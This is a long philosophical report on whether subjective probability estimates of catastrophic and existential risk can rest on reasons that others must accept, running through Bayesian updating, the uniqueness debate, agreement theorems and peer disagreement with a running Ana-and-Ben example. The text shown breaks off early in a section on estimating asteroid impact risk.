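# Whether subjective probability estimates of catastrophic risk can be justified by shared reasons

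## What it means to give reasons for a probability

A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Researchers, forecasters and officials state credences when they discuss catastrophic risk (the chance of harm on a global scale, such as mass death or the collapse of civilisation) and existential risk (the chance of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Most of these events have never happened, so no record can show whose number is right, and informed people often differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The shared-reasons requirement is a proposed rule that a credence used in argument or policy must rest on reasons any reasonable observer would accept. Such an observer is an idealised person who knows the available evidence, reasons without error and has no stake in the answer.

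Suppose Ana and Ben have read the same literature on engineered pandemics. Ana puts the chance that such a pandemic destroys civilisation this century at 0.1%, and Ben puts it at 10%. Gaps of this size are common. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) cites a forecasting tournament in which the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction through AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. What reasons Ana and Ben could give that the other would have to accept depends partly on what a probability is.

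### Two readings of probability

On the frequency reading, the probability of an event is the proportion of cases in a reference class (the set of cases chosen for comparison) in which the event occurs. Someone who pulls the lever of an unfamiliar slot machine 1,000 times and wins 200 times can estimate the chance of a win at about 20%. This example comes from *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's write-up of an interview with a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk. Such a count is about as strong as a shared reason can be, because anyone who doubts the estimate can repeat the test.

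The frequency interpretation has trouble with events that happen once or never. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Alan Hájek discusses this "problem of the single case" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), along with a second problem that matters even more for Ana and Ben. One person belongs to many reference classes (men, non-smokers, philosophy professors), and the share who live to 80 differs from class to class, so it is unclear which share is that person's probability of living to 80. The frequentist Richard von Mises held that none of them is, since "probability of death" means nothing for a single individual. If Ana counts natural pandemics over the past thousand years and Ben counts laboratory accidents since 1950, each may report a true frequency, and if probabilities are just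 frequencies, the two do not contradict each other.

The degree-of-belief reading, also called Bayesian, treats a probability as a measure of a person's confidence. The classic definition uses betting. A person's credence in an event is the price, in pounds, at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. This definition is hard to apply to catastrophes because the bettor may not survive to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers therefore ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not she would place the bet.

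On this reading, one-off events can have probabilities, and frequencies can still be reasons for those probabilities. Beard's example in Hear This Idea is a new aircraft design that has never flown. A strict frequentist can't estimate its crash risk until some of the aircraft have crashed. A Bayesian starts from the crash rate of aircraft in general, then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the design, such as its wings. But the adjustment is a personal judgement, and another engineer may adjust differently.

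### Coherence and Bayes' rule

Followers of the degree-of-belief reading do require one thing of everybody, which is that their credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose Ben gave 10% to a catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 5% to one from nuclear war, treated the two as incompatible, and yet gave only 12% to one or the other happening. Using bets that each pay 100, a bookmaker could sell him the separate bets for 10 and 5, buy the combined bet from him for 12, and keep 3 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose credences are coherent.

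So Ana can insist that Ben's probabilities add up to 100%, but she can't use coherence to show that his 10% is too high, because 10% for and 90% against are as coherent as her own 0.1% and 99.9%. Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares coherence in credences to consistency in ordinary beliefs. A person's beliefs can be consistent and all be false, and coherence doesn't give us a standard for judging credences the way we judge beliefs by their truth.

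Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) make the same point in *Rationality of Belief* with the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails the preliminary exams, he updates correctly and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to see his talent. He is deluded even though he has broken no rule of probability.

The student's updating follows Bayes' rule, which governs how a credence should respond to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

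odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A person's prior is their credence in a claim before they take a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ana and Ben learn of a laboratory accident and agree that it is ten times more probable if the catastrophe will happen than if it won't. Ana's odds rise from 1/999 to 10/999, a credence of about 1%, and Ben's odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9, a credence of about 53%.

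| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before the evidence | 0.1% | 10% |
| Odds before the evidence | 1 to 999 | 1 to 9 |
| Credence after a likelihood ratio of 10 | 1% | 53% |
| Credence after a likelihood ratio of 10,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

Ana and Ben have accepted the same evidence, given it the same weight and made no mistake, yet Ben's odds are still 111 times Ana's. James Joyce's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains why scientists still value the rule. People with different priors can often agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, for instance because they know the relevant frequencies, and any remaining disagreement then comes from their priors. The encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* entry similarly notes that likelihoods can often be calculated from an explicit statistical model, whereas prior plausibility is often vague.

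The last row of the table shows the usual hope for agreement, that enough evidence will outweigh the priors. No evidence can outweigh a prior of exactly 0 or 1, which is the student's problem. Evidence about catastrophes is rarely strong enough, and survival provides very little. If one hypothesis puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% per century and another puts it at 0.1%, a century without catastrophe has a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.999 on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. At that rate, it takes about 22 such centuries to shift the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of ten. Analysts may even dispute the likelihood ratio. After a near miss in a nuclear crisis, one sees a fragile system and another sees safeguards that worked. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) therefore judge, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, that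 priors, which hardly matter in most of science, matter disproportionately for existential risk.

### Three strengths of the requirement

Writers on catastrophic risk have proposed at least three standards that a credence should meet beyond coherence, and a credence can meet one of them but fail another.

The weak version requires only that people state their reasons. Beard and colleagues include this requirement in the degree-of-belief reading itself. On their account, anyone who holds a subjective probability must explain how they arrived at it, so that others can challenge the reasons or update the number. Ana and Ben can both do this. Stating reasons is useful because a reason can turn out to be false, unlike a bare number, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons are good. Beard and colleagues mention Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like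 the one over Cuba in 1962, and who openly picked his evidence so as not to seem alarmist. He meets the weak requirement because his readers know exactly what to object to.

The middle version appeals to a reasonable observer, as in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which takes the probability of an existential risk to be roughly "the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should assign" on the evidence now available. Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, published a decade earlier, used "the best current subjective estimate", which leaves open what makes an estimate the best. The word "should" in the later definition means that Ana and Ben can be wrong, however sincere and coherent they are. If the ideal observer would assign 2%, both are mistaken. The probability can also change over time, because the evidence changes. Bostrom gives the example of an empty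 cave, which is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Finding no lion would not show that the caution was unreasonable.

Nobody can consult this observer, though, so Ana and Ben can each insist that the observer would agree with them. The definition specifies what they disagree about but gives them no way to settle it. Philosophers who believe in an objective degree of support between evidence and hypothesis face the same complaint. Timothy Williamson, one of them, replies that one should resist demands for an operational definition and carry on theorising with a vague but powerful notion. That may be sound advice in philosophy, but it is less helpful to two people who need to agree on a biosecurity budget.

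Bostrom also makes the observer's task harder by wanting the credence to allow for mistakes in the analysis behind it. Suppose a study puts a disaster at one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that the study contains a crucial flaw, and the disaster has a one in a hundred chance if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in 100,000 to the risk, ten thousand times the study's own figure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for such errors but object that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice must eventually guess. They overstate the case slightly, because the rate at which respected analyses have failed in the past is some guide to the chance of a flaw. But using that rate raises the reference class problem again, since someone has to decide which past analyses resemble the present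 one.

In the strong version, giving reasons for a probability means giving reasons that no reasonable person could reject. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this standard to governments, which they think should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasts made for private or academic use. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for evidence, because probabilities "carry no authority by themselves".

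Taken literally, the strong version of the demand would rule out every probability. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that any way of persuading a sceptic relies on some basic assumptions that nobody can prove, and that even a car insurer chooses a reference class by intuition. But the insurer's choice makes little difference. Estimates might vary by 20% or so from one set of past drivers to another, which is good enough for setting premiums. The workable form of the demand is therefore that any remaining differences between reasonable people be too small to matter for the decision. Ana and Ben fail it because their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. They would fail it even if the ideal observer agreed with one of them, as long as the other had reasonable grounds for doubt.

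### What people can share

"Shared reasons" can also mean that people share evidence, a method, a range of probabilities or a single number. People can share one of these without sharing the next.

Ana and Ben already share their evidence and still disagree. A shared method can also fail to produce agreement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research on enhanced viruses starts a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. The estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because the inputs were different.

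People can agree on a range more easily than on a single number, but the range may be too wide to be useful. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher named Love on the chance of another geomagnetic storm as severe as the Carrington event of 1859. After comparing two statistical estimates, Love could say only that it lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Even so, a range may be all that the evidence supports. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of an impending war. Past wars are not repetitions of one experiment, so their frequency does not settle the probability of this one. People also know too much about war and peace to default to 50% for lack of information. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that it can be irrational to hold a precise credence that the evidence does not support.

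Two people can give the same probability for different reasons. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a coin that its owner has tossed 1,000 times, with 500 heads, and a stranger's coin about which the owner knows nothing. The owner gives each coin a 50% chance of heads, and Gilboa and colleagues object that the Bayesian approach cannot tell the two cases apart. A Bayesian can reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. Ten heads in a row should barely move the estimate for the familiar coin, while someone who began by treating every possible bias of the stranger's coin as equally likely should now give heads about 92%. This reply is correct, but it concedes that people who state the same credence may have different grounds for it and may disagree once they see new evidence.

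### Direct and indirect reasons

So far Ana and Ben have traded direct reasons, which concern the event itself: how often laboratories leak, how fast a virus could spread, how well hospitals would cope. People also accept probabilities for indirect reasons, which concern the reliability of the person or procedure that produced the number. Someone who hears a trusted weather forecaster give a 10% chance of rain may adopt 10% without knowing any meteorology. Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the rule: given that the expert's probability for a claim is x, one's own credence in the claim should be x. The rule has exceptions. For example, seeing rain fall overrides any forecast.

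Ben could offer Ana his track record as an indirect reason. If his past forecasts have been excellent, she might move towards 10% even if she finds all his arguments weak. She would first have to accept that skill on other questions carries over to engineered pandemics, which she could reasonably doubt. Indirect reasons are also awkward for a government. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, a forecaster who gives odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, but an official who acts on a forecaster's number has to explain it to the public and needs the forecaster to provide that explanation.

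This report begins with direct reasons. It considers whether a body of evidence can support only one credence, then turns to historical records, models, and arguments that divide a catastrophe into steps. Elicitation, the use of set procedures to obtain probabilities from people, usually experts, involves both direct and indirect reasons. The experts have reasons about the event, and the procedure is supposed to give everyone else a reason to trust the experts. Debate tests whether direct reasons change the minds of people who disagree. Averages and track records provide almost only indirect reasons. Lawmakers have to act even when neither kind of reason settles the probability, so the later sections cover whether a contested probability can justify a law and how to choose a policy when the reasons support only a range.

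## Whether the same evidence supports only one probability

Ana and Ben share their evidence, and both are coherent. Whether one of them must still be wrong depends on how many credences their evidence allows. According to the uniqueness thesis, which the philosophers Richard Feldman and Roger White defended in the 2000s, a body of evidence makes at most one credence in a claim rational. If so, at least one of the two has misjudged the evidence and could in principle find the mistake. Permissivists think that some bodies of evidence allow several rational credences, so Ana's 0.1% and Ben's 10% might both be rational.

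Many permissivists accept that some evidence supports only one probability, as Horowitz notes in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*. Anyone who knows that a coin is fair, for example, should give heads 50%. Uniqueness also comes in milder and stricter forms. Titelbaum and Kopec note in *Plausible Permissivism* that evidence might support a credence of exactly 0.7 even though someone who settles on 0.69 isn't being irrational, since nobody can work out the right answer to the last decimal place. That leeway is too small to cover a hundredfold difference. The question for Ana and Ben is whether their evidence supports the claim to any definite degree.

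Titelbaum and Kopec think the same evidence often doesn't support only one probability. They argue that unless evidence logically entails or refutes a claim, it may support the claim only relative to a person's epistemic standards, meaning how she weighs considerations such as simplicity against fit with the data. In Bayesian terms, her standards are a prior that comes before any evidence and fixes how she would respond to whatever she might learn. On this account, no one can say what the evidence supports without specifying the standards, just as no one can say how far away Paris is without specifying a starting point.

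### The search for a number that evidence fixes

If uniqueness is true, something must make one number the right one. The classic proposal comes from John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which treats probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, similar to entailment but weaker. Evidence that entails a conclusion gives it probability 1, evidence that contradicts it gives it probability 0, and other evidence supports it to some degree in between. Like the validity of a proof, that degree doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. Keynes thought that people perceive some of these relations directly and infer others from them. But he also thought that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that some pairs of probabilities can't even be ranked.

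Frank Ramsey replied in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that he did not perceive any such relations. He suspected that other people didn't either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between two given propositions. He took the simplest possible case and asked how strongly "that is blue" supports "this is red". Ordinary entailment is easiest to see between short, simple sentences, so partial entailment should be too, but nobody is sure of the answer.

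A follower of Keynes can say that evidence really does support a claim to a particular degree, and that people are bad at perceiving it. Even if this is true, when Ana perceives weak support and Ben perceives strong support, neither can offer the real degree of support as a reason, because neither can point to it. Keynes himself gave up part of his view in a 1931 review of Ramsey's papers. He granted that the basis of people's degrees of belief is part of their human make-up, perhaps a product of natural selection, and closer to perception and memory than to formal logic.

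The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence gives no reason to favour one over another. It seemed to provide numerical probabilities without any special perception, but the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

| Possibilities for this century | Cases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 2 | 1/2, or 50% |
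| Catastrophe through nuclear war, a pandemic, AI, an asteroid or a volcano; no catastrophe | 6 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe, with one of five continents ending the century richest | 6 | 1/6, or 17% |

Keynes knew of this problem and limited the principle to alternatives that nobody can split further into alternatives of the same kind. But people can always split "catastrophe" further. Numerical ranges cause the same problem. Suppose a mediator tells Ana and Ben to treat every value between 0.1% and 10% as equally likely, which gives an average of about 5%. If the mediator instead treats every *order of magnitude* as equally likely, so that 0.1% to 1% gets as much weight as 1% to 10%, the average is about 2%. Both procedures look neutral, and the evidence on pandemics favours neither.

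Gilboa and colleagues find the principle convincing in only two kinds of case. One is physical symmetry, as between the two sides of a coin. In the other, equal probabilities emerge as the possibilities are divided ever more finely, as with the red and black slots of a roulette wheel. The outbreak of a war fits neither. If a Martian who knew nothing about wars on Earth were asked for the probability of one, they think it would be irrational for the Martian to answer "50%" instead of admitting ignorance.

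Rudolf Carnap made the most ambitious attempt to find principles that would fix a number for every claim and every body of evidence. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, calls the attempt heroic but a failure, and thinks that defenders of uniqueness must now accept a great many brute facts. For example, a person's evidence would have to support one exact credence in the claim that more than three hundred elephants exist. Some exact number of black ravens, say 28, would have to make it rational to believe that all ravens are black, when 27 would not. General principles such as "prefer the best explanation" don't provide these numbers. A defender of uniqueness could accept the brute facts, since moral and mathematical facts may be brute as well. But a brute fact about the right credence meets the shared-reasons requirement no better than an intuition does, because the person who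 cites it can't explain it to anyone who disagrees.

### Why coherence cannot take its place

Economists have mostly not relied on the idea that the same evidence supports only one probability. They call a person's beliefs rational if the beliefs are coherent and change in line with Bayes' rule. Gilboa and colleagues argue that coherence is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief.

The deluded graduate student is coherent throughout, so coherence isn't sufficient for rationality. Gilboa and colleagues contrast beliefs with tastes. A rational person may dislike the smell of tobacco, but it isn't rational to believe that smoking is harmless.

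Their less familiar argument is that coherence isn't necessary for rationality. Coherence in the economists' sense requires a person to have a precise probability for everything uncertain, even when she has almost no evidence. The usual defence is that if her preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, she acts as if she had precise probabilities, and an observer can work out what they are. Gilboa and colleagues answer with the example of Bob, who must choose between a sure outcome and a gamble on whether nuclear war breaks out in Asia within five years. Bob has no sensible preference until he has considered how likely the war is, so his preferences can't be the source of his probability. If his evidence doesn't support a precise number, he can rationally decline to have one.

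Gilboa and colleagues also explain why priors are so hard to justify. Economic theorists often describe the world in enough detail to include everything a person might ever learn. Her prior over this description is what she believed before learning any of it, so no evidence is left to justify the prior, even though evidence can justify her later credences. Gilboa and colleagues direct this criticism at all-encompassing models. They accept Bayesian methods for limited problems, especially when similar ones have come up before. Ana and Ben have much less information to work with. They could give a set of priors instead of a single number, and a later section considers how to choose a policy on that basis.

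### Whether a person's standards are arbitrary

The everyday case for permissivism is that informed people often disagree without seeming irrational. In an example Schoenfield takes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be surprising if everyone on one side were irrational. Defenders of uniqueness could reply, drawing on Alvin Goldman's work, that two people rarely share all their evidence because their life experiences differ. Schoenfield responds that the relevant evidence about dinosaurs is in books and papers that both sides have read. If a memory of the layout of grocery stores in Ohio also counted as relevant, we could no longer say that palaeontologists have more relevant evidence than philosophers do.

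This response works less well for catastrophes than for dinosaurs. Someone who has worked in a high-security laboratory and watched tired colleagues skip steps has relevant evidence that is hard to put in a paper. If some of the gap between Ana's and Ben's estimates comes from such experience, they can narrow it by describing what they have seen. That is a good reason to ask people where their numbers come from, even if uniqueness is true.

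White's best-known argument for uniqueness is that permissivism would make belief arbitrary. Suppose a person's evidence allows her to believe either a claim or its opposite. She could study the evidence, or she could randomly take one of two pills, each of which produces one of the beliefs. If both beliefs are equally rational, White argues, studying the evidence gives her no better chance of reaching the truth than taking a pill. In another version, a student knows that two universities would train him to read the same evidence in opposite ways. He might as well choose between them, and so between the opinions, for a reason as irrelevant as the weather on campus. Titelbaum and Kopec add that the philosopher G. A. Cohen told a similar story about his own generation, whose views on a central question in the philosophy of language depended on whether they had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

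Schoenfield answers that the two options don't look equal to the person choosing. Part of having epistemic standards is thinking that they lead to true beliefs, so the person expects to do better by applying hers than by taking a pill, even if she admits that other people's standards are also rational. Schoenfield concedes that the person has no independent reason to trust her standards, but adds that a defender of uniqueness has none either, because any argument for a way of reasoning must use some way of reasoning.

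Titelbaum and Kopec reply that luck also affects what evidence people encounter. A student at a religious college might see only true but carefully chosen facts that count against evolution, while a student at a secular college sees the opposite selection. Nobody concludes from this that beliefs shouldn't follow evidence. White responds that most evidence points towards the truth, so a random share of it is still helpful. Titelbaum and Kopec answer that most standards for assessing evidence may also point towards the truth, because evolution and culture have probably weeded out ways of reasoning that fail in daily life. For instance, the human visual system seems to interpret images as if light came from above, which is usually correct.

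The "Reasoning Room" example is meant to show that several standards for judging evidence can be reliable at once. Ten people with the same evidence judge one hypothesis after another. Each time, nine agree and are right, and one dissents and is wrong. The dissenter changes unpredictably, so each person is right 90% of the time. Each can therefore rationally trust her own conclusion, even though she knows someone in the room disagrees. Her reasoning is far more reliable than taking a pill that gives her a belief with a 50% chance of being right.

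The Reasoning Room is a good answer to White for everyday reasoning. It doesn't carry over well to human extinction, because the people in the room have a track record and nobody has one for extinction. Evolution also can't have weeded out bad ways of estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. Titelbaum and Kopec limit their claim to "everyday, useful hypotheses" and note that, until very recently, humanity's evidence about the microscopic world would have badly misled even a perfectly rational reader. So Ben may be rational to trust his standards, as Schoenfield argues, even if Ana has no reason to trust them.

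Feldman wrote that once people have discussed an issue fully, their different starting points are in the open too, and each person needs a reason to prefer her own. Titelbaum and Kopec suggest two replies. A person's standards may be the point of view from which she assesses reasons, so they neither have nor need supporting evidence. Or she may have reasons to prefer them that aren't evidence, such as her goals.

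Thomas Kelly's *Online Papers* web page summarises his case against the idea that evidence always singles out one rational attitude "for any agent". He has explored an appeal to believers' goals, drawing on William James's remark that believers want both to gain truth and to avoid error. In Horowitz's version of Kelly's example, two people share their evidence about an election. One cares more about believing the truth and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both are reasonable.

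Horowitz argues that caring more about error doesn't justify a different credence. Her argument uses scoring rules, which grade a probability once the outcome is known. One such rule, applied to whether a Democrat will win an election, sets the penalty as the square of the distance between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the Democrat wins and 0 otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she keeps that credence. If she moves to 0.6, she expects 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. Under all the rules that theorists commonly accept, however they weigh large errors against small ones, each person expects her own credence to score best. Caring more about error therefore gives someone at 0.7 no reason to move to 0.6.

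Her argument matters for catastrophic risk because people sometimes defend a high estimate as the cautious one. Ben may think that underestimating the risk of a pandemic is worse than overestimating it. That is a reason to spend more on prevention at any given credence, but not to assign a probability of 10%.

### Evidence that accumulates

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when enough shared evidence will outweigh different priors. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of observations, update by Bayes' rule, and agree in advance about which sets of possible histories have probability zero. Each is then certain that the differences between their probabilities for everything still to come will shrink toward zero.

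The proof can be explained with a running ratio. This is the probability that Ana gave in advance to everything observed so far, divided by the probability that Ben gave to the same observations. Each new observation multiplies the ratio by Ana's probability for that observation divided by Ben's. Because Ana and Ben agree about what has no chance of happening, the ratio eventually settles at a positive, finite value. Once it has settled, the multipliers must be close to 1, so Ana and Ben now give almost the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

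The condition about zero probabilities is stricter than it looks. Suppose Ana were certain that the chance of a catastrophe in every century is exactly 0.1%, and Ben were certain that it is exactly 10%. Both would give some probability to every finite sequence of centuries with and without catastrophe. But over an endless history, Ben would expect a tenth of centuries to bring catastrophe, and Ana would give that outcome probability zero. Their probabilities would therefore never merge.

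Now suppose Ben and Ana are both open-minded. Ben reasons as if he had already seen ten centuries with one catastrophe among them, and Ana as if she had seen a thousand centuries with one. After *n* further centuries without a catastrophe, Ben's credence for the next century is 1/(10 + *n*) and Ana's is 1/(1,000 + *n*). After ten such centuries, Ben's credence has fallen to 5% and Ana's is still about 0.1%. Their credences come within a factor of two after 980 such centuries, or 98,000 years.

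So even when the theorem's conditions hold, it can be of no practical use, because it sets no deadline for agreement. Other conditions fail for unprecedented events. Extinction would leave no one to make further observations. New technology also raises possibilities that nobody had thought of, and people can't update a prior they never had. If the question is whether a catastrophe happens this century, Ana and Ben will certainly agree by 2101 if they or their successors are alive, but the budget will have been spent long before then.

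In the meantime, evidence arrives in small pieces. Suppose Ana and Ben read a report that a dangerous virus escaped from a laboratory's inner rooms but the outer barriers stopped it. If they agree that this report is five times as probable if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't, both multiply their odds of catastrophe by five. If Ana instead thinks the report is one-fifth as probable if the catastrophe will happen, she divides her odds by five.

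| | Ana | Ben | Ben's odds divided by Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.1% | 10% | 111 |
| Both use a likelihood ratio of 5 | 0.5% | 35.7% | 111 |
| Ben uses 5, Ana uses 1/5 | 0.02% | 35.7% | 2,775 |

If Ana and Ben agree on how strongly the report supports the claim that the catastrophe will happen, the ratio of their odds again stays the same, though the gap between their probabilities grows from about 10 to about 35 percentage points. If they disagree on this, the same report moves their probabilities much further apart, and both can still be following Bayes' rule. They can disagree because the catastrophe could happen in many different ways. Ben mostly imagines that viruses escape all the time, so an escape raises his estimate. Ana mostly imagines that the outer barriers are weak, so a barrier that held lowers hers. How likely each of them thinks the report would be if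 the claim were true depends on how much weight they give each scenario, and those weights are also priors.

### Agreement between people who share a prior

Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem seems to show that people can reach agreement without waiting for more evidence. It assumes that two people have the same prior and that each updates it correctly on their private information. It also assumes that their resulting credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann proved that under these assumptions the two credences must be equal.

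Two people can come to agree on a probability without giving each other any arguments. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 1% probability of a catastrophe. Ana reads a confidential report with a likelihood ratio of 10 and moves to 9.2%. Ben reads a separate report with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and moves to 0.5%. They then tell each other their new probabilities and nothing else. Because each knows where the other started, each can work out the likelihood ratio of the other's report. If the reports are independent, both multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 10 and by 1/2 and arrive at 4.8%.

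The general proof begins with a list of all the ways the world might be. Ana's information sorts the list into blocks, with two possibilities in the same block if she can't tell them apart, and Ben's information sorts it into different blocks. If their credences are common knowledge, then it is also common knowledge that the truth lies in some set of possibilities, M, which can be divided into whole blocks of Ana's or into whole blocks of Ben's. Ana has the same credence, *a*, in every one of her blocks within M. The probability of the event given M is an average over those blocks, so it must also be *a*. By the same reasoning, it must equal Ben's credence, *b*. With a common prior there is only one probability of the event given M, so *a* equals *b*. With two different priors there are two such probabilities, one from each prior, and the proof no longer shows that *a* equals *b*.

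The original Ana and Ben have no private reports to reveal. They disagree only because their priors differ, and Aumann's theorem assumes that priors are the same. Many economists assume a common prior. Gilboa and colleagues trace this practice to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who imagined the players reasoning before any of them had an identity. The usual justification is that rational people should disagree only when they have different information. But that is the uniqueness thesis, so using Aumann's theorem to argue for uniqueness would be circular.

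Common knowledge is also a demanding condition. People often wonder whether someone giving an alarming estimate wants funding or attention, or whether someone giving a reassuring one has a product to sell. The theorem is still useful for diagnosing disagreements. If two people have honestly exchanged credences, trust each other's reasoning and still differ, private information can't be the whole explanation, and they should look at their priors.

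### Whether disagreement is itself a reason to move

Suppose Ana and Ben have finished comparing arguments, and Ana still regards Ben as her epistemic peer, meaning that he is as well informed as she is and as likely to be right. She might take his 10% as evidence that she has made a mistake. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", on which she should give Ben's conclusion the same weight as her own. Elga argues that otherwise she could become confident that she is the better judge just by counting their disagreements and assuming that Ben made most of the mistakes. That would be absurd, since she would have learned nothing about who was right.

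David Christensen reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither should go on assuming that the other made the mistake. As Jackson and LaFore summarise the dispute, Christensen thinks it seems dogmatic to keep one's earlier attitude in such cases, whereas Kelly denied in a 2005 paper that a peer's disagreement requires any change. Kelly argued that the original evidence determines what it is rational to believe, so if Ana has assessed it correctly and Ben hasn't, his error doesn't make her conclusion less rational. This is persuasive as an account of what an ideal observer would do, but Ana can't tell from her own point of view whether she is the one who assessed the evidence correctly.

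Kelly later asked why permissivists in particular should change their credences when they meet disagreement. If Ana already accepts that both credences are reasonable, she learns nothing new about whether hers is reasonable by meeting Ben. Titelbaum and Kopec answer with an example called the Reasoning Room. A person there has a credence of 0.9 in a hypothesis and asks one randomly chosen colleague, who disagrees. If the hypothesis is true, only one of her nine colleagues disagrees with her, so the chance of picking that colleague was 1/9. If it is false, all nine disagree. Her odds of 9 to 1 therefore fall to 1 to 1, and her credence should drop to 0.5. The disagreement is new evidence about whether the hypothesis is true, even though it reveals no fault in her earlier reasoning.

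This seems the right way to think about disagreement, because it treats Ben's opinion as evidence, whose strength depends on how much more probable that opinion is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. In the Reasoning Room everyone knows how much more probable it is, but nobody has data on how often people like Ben are right about engineered pandemics. Ana may also have known for years that many researchers give estimates near 10%, so meeting one more of them should hardly change her estimate. Even giving both opinions equal weight doesn't determine a single number, since the average of their credences is about 5% and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1%.

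Critics of the equal weight view worry that it would force people to suspend judgement on almost everything interesting. Elga replies that it wouldn't, because people in a tangled controversy also disagree about many related matters, which gives each of them grounds for not counting the other as a peer. If Ana thinks that Ben is also wrong about nuclear war, laboratory safety and the competence of governments, she need not give him equal weight on pandemics. This reply avoids the absurd result but has a serious drawback, because the duty to compromise then weakens where people disagree most deeply. A later section describes the results of experiments that test whether experts change their estimates when they meet.

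### What the requirement still rules out

Suppose permissivism is true. Ana's 0.1% and Ben's 10% may then both be rational, but reasonable observers can still reject many other credences, and people who share very little else can use the same grounds for doing so. Extreme permissivists accept only the rules of probability as limits on a prior. More moderate ones, whose view Titelbaum and Kopec also describe, exclude priors that are unreasonable on their face. Between them, these limits exclude:

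- Credences that break the rules of probability, such as a lower credence in human extinction from any cause than in human extinction through a pandemic.
- Credences that conflict with what the evidence logically entails, or with chances that everyone knows, as for a fair coin.
- Complete certainty about matters of fact that are still open, which leaves a person as unable to learn as the deluded student.
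- Priors that run against experience. The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave the example of a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never found them rotten, but who gives a probability of 2/3 to rotten grapes on the next visit. Suppes was prepared to call this unreasonable, though he wasn't prepared to say which probability was best.
- Credences that rest on a factual mistake, such as a miscounted record of laboratory accidents, once somebody has pointed it out.
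- Switching standards when it suits. White objected that a permissivist could ignore new evidence by adopting, after the fact, the lower starting point of someone equally rational. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that different people may have different standards, but each person has to stick to her own. If Ben thinks that the laboratory leak has a likelihood ratio of 5, he must move from 10% to 35.7%, and he can't stay at 10% on the grounds that a reasonable person with a lower prior would now be there.

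## Estimates from historical records and models

Differences between priors matter less when people can consult a long record of similar events. Among global catastrophes, asteroid impacts come closest to having such a record. Nobody has seen an impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can count smaller impacts and work out how much rarer the large ones should be.

### Asteroid impacts

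For this calculation, researchers first count small impacts, using craters and observations of the sky. They then fit a size–frequency law, which describes how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. The last input is a damage threshold, the size of the smallest impact that would cause the catastrophe. Beard and colleagues find that studies of solar flares and biological weapons also fit size–frequency laws. These studies assume a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the frequency by a fixed amount.

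Suppose, in round numbers, that asteroids at least 100 metres across strike once every 10,000 years, and that impacts become a hundred times rarer with each tenfold increase in diameter. The annual probability of catastrophe then depends on how large an asteroid must be for its impact to count as catastrophic.

| Smallest asteroid that causes the catastrophe | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 in 1 million |
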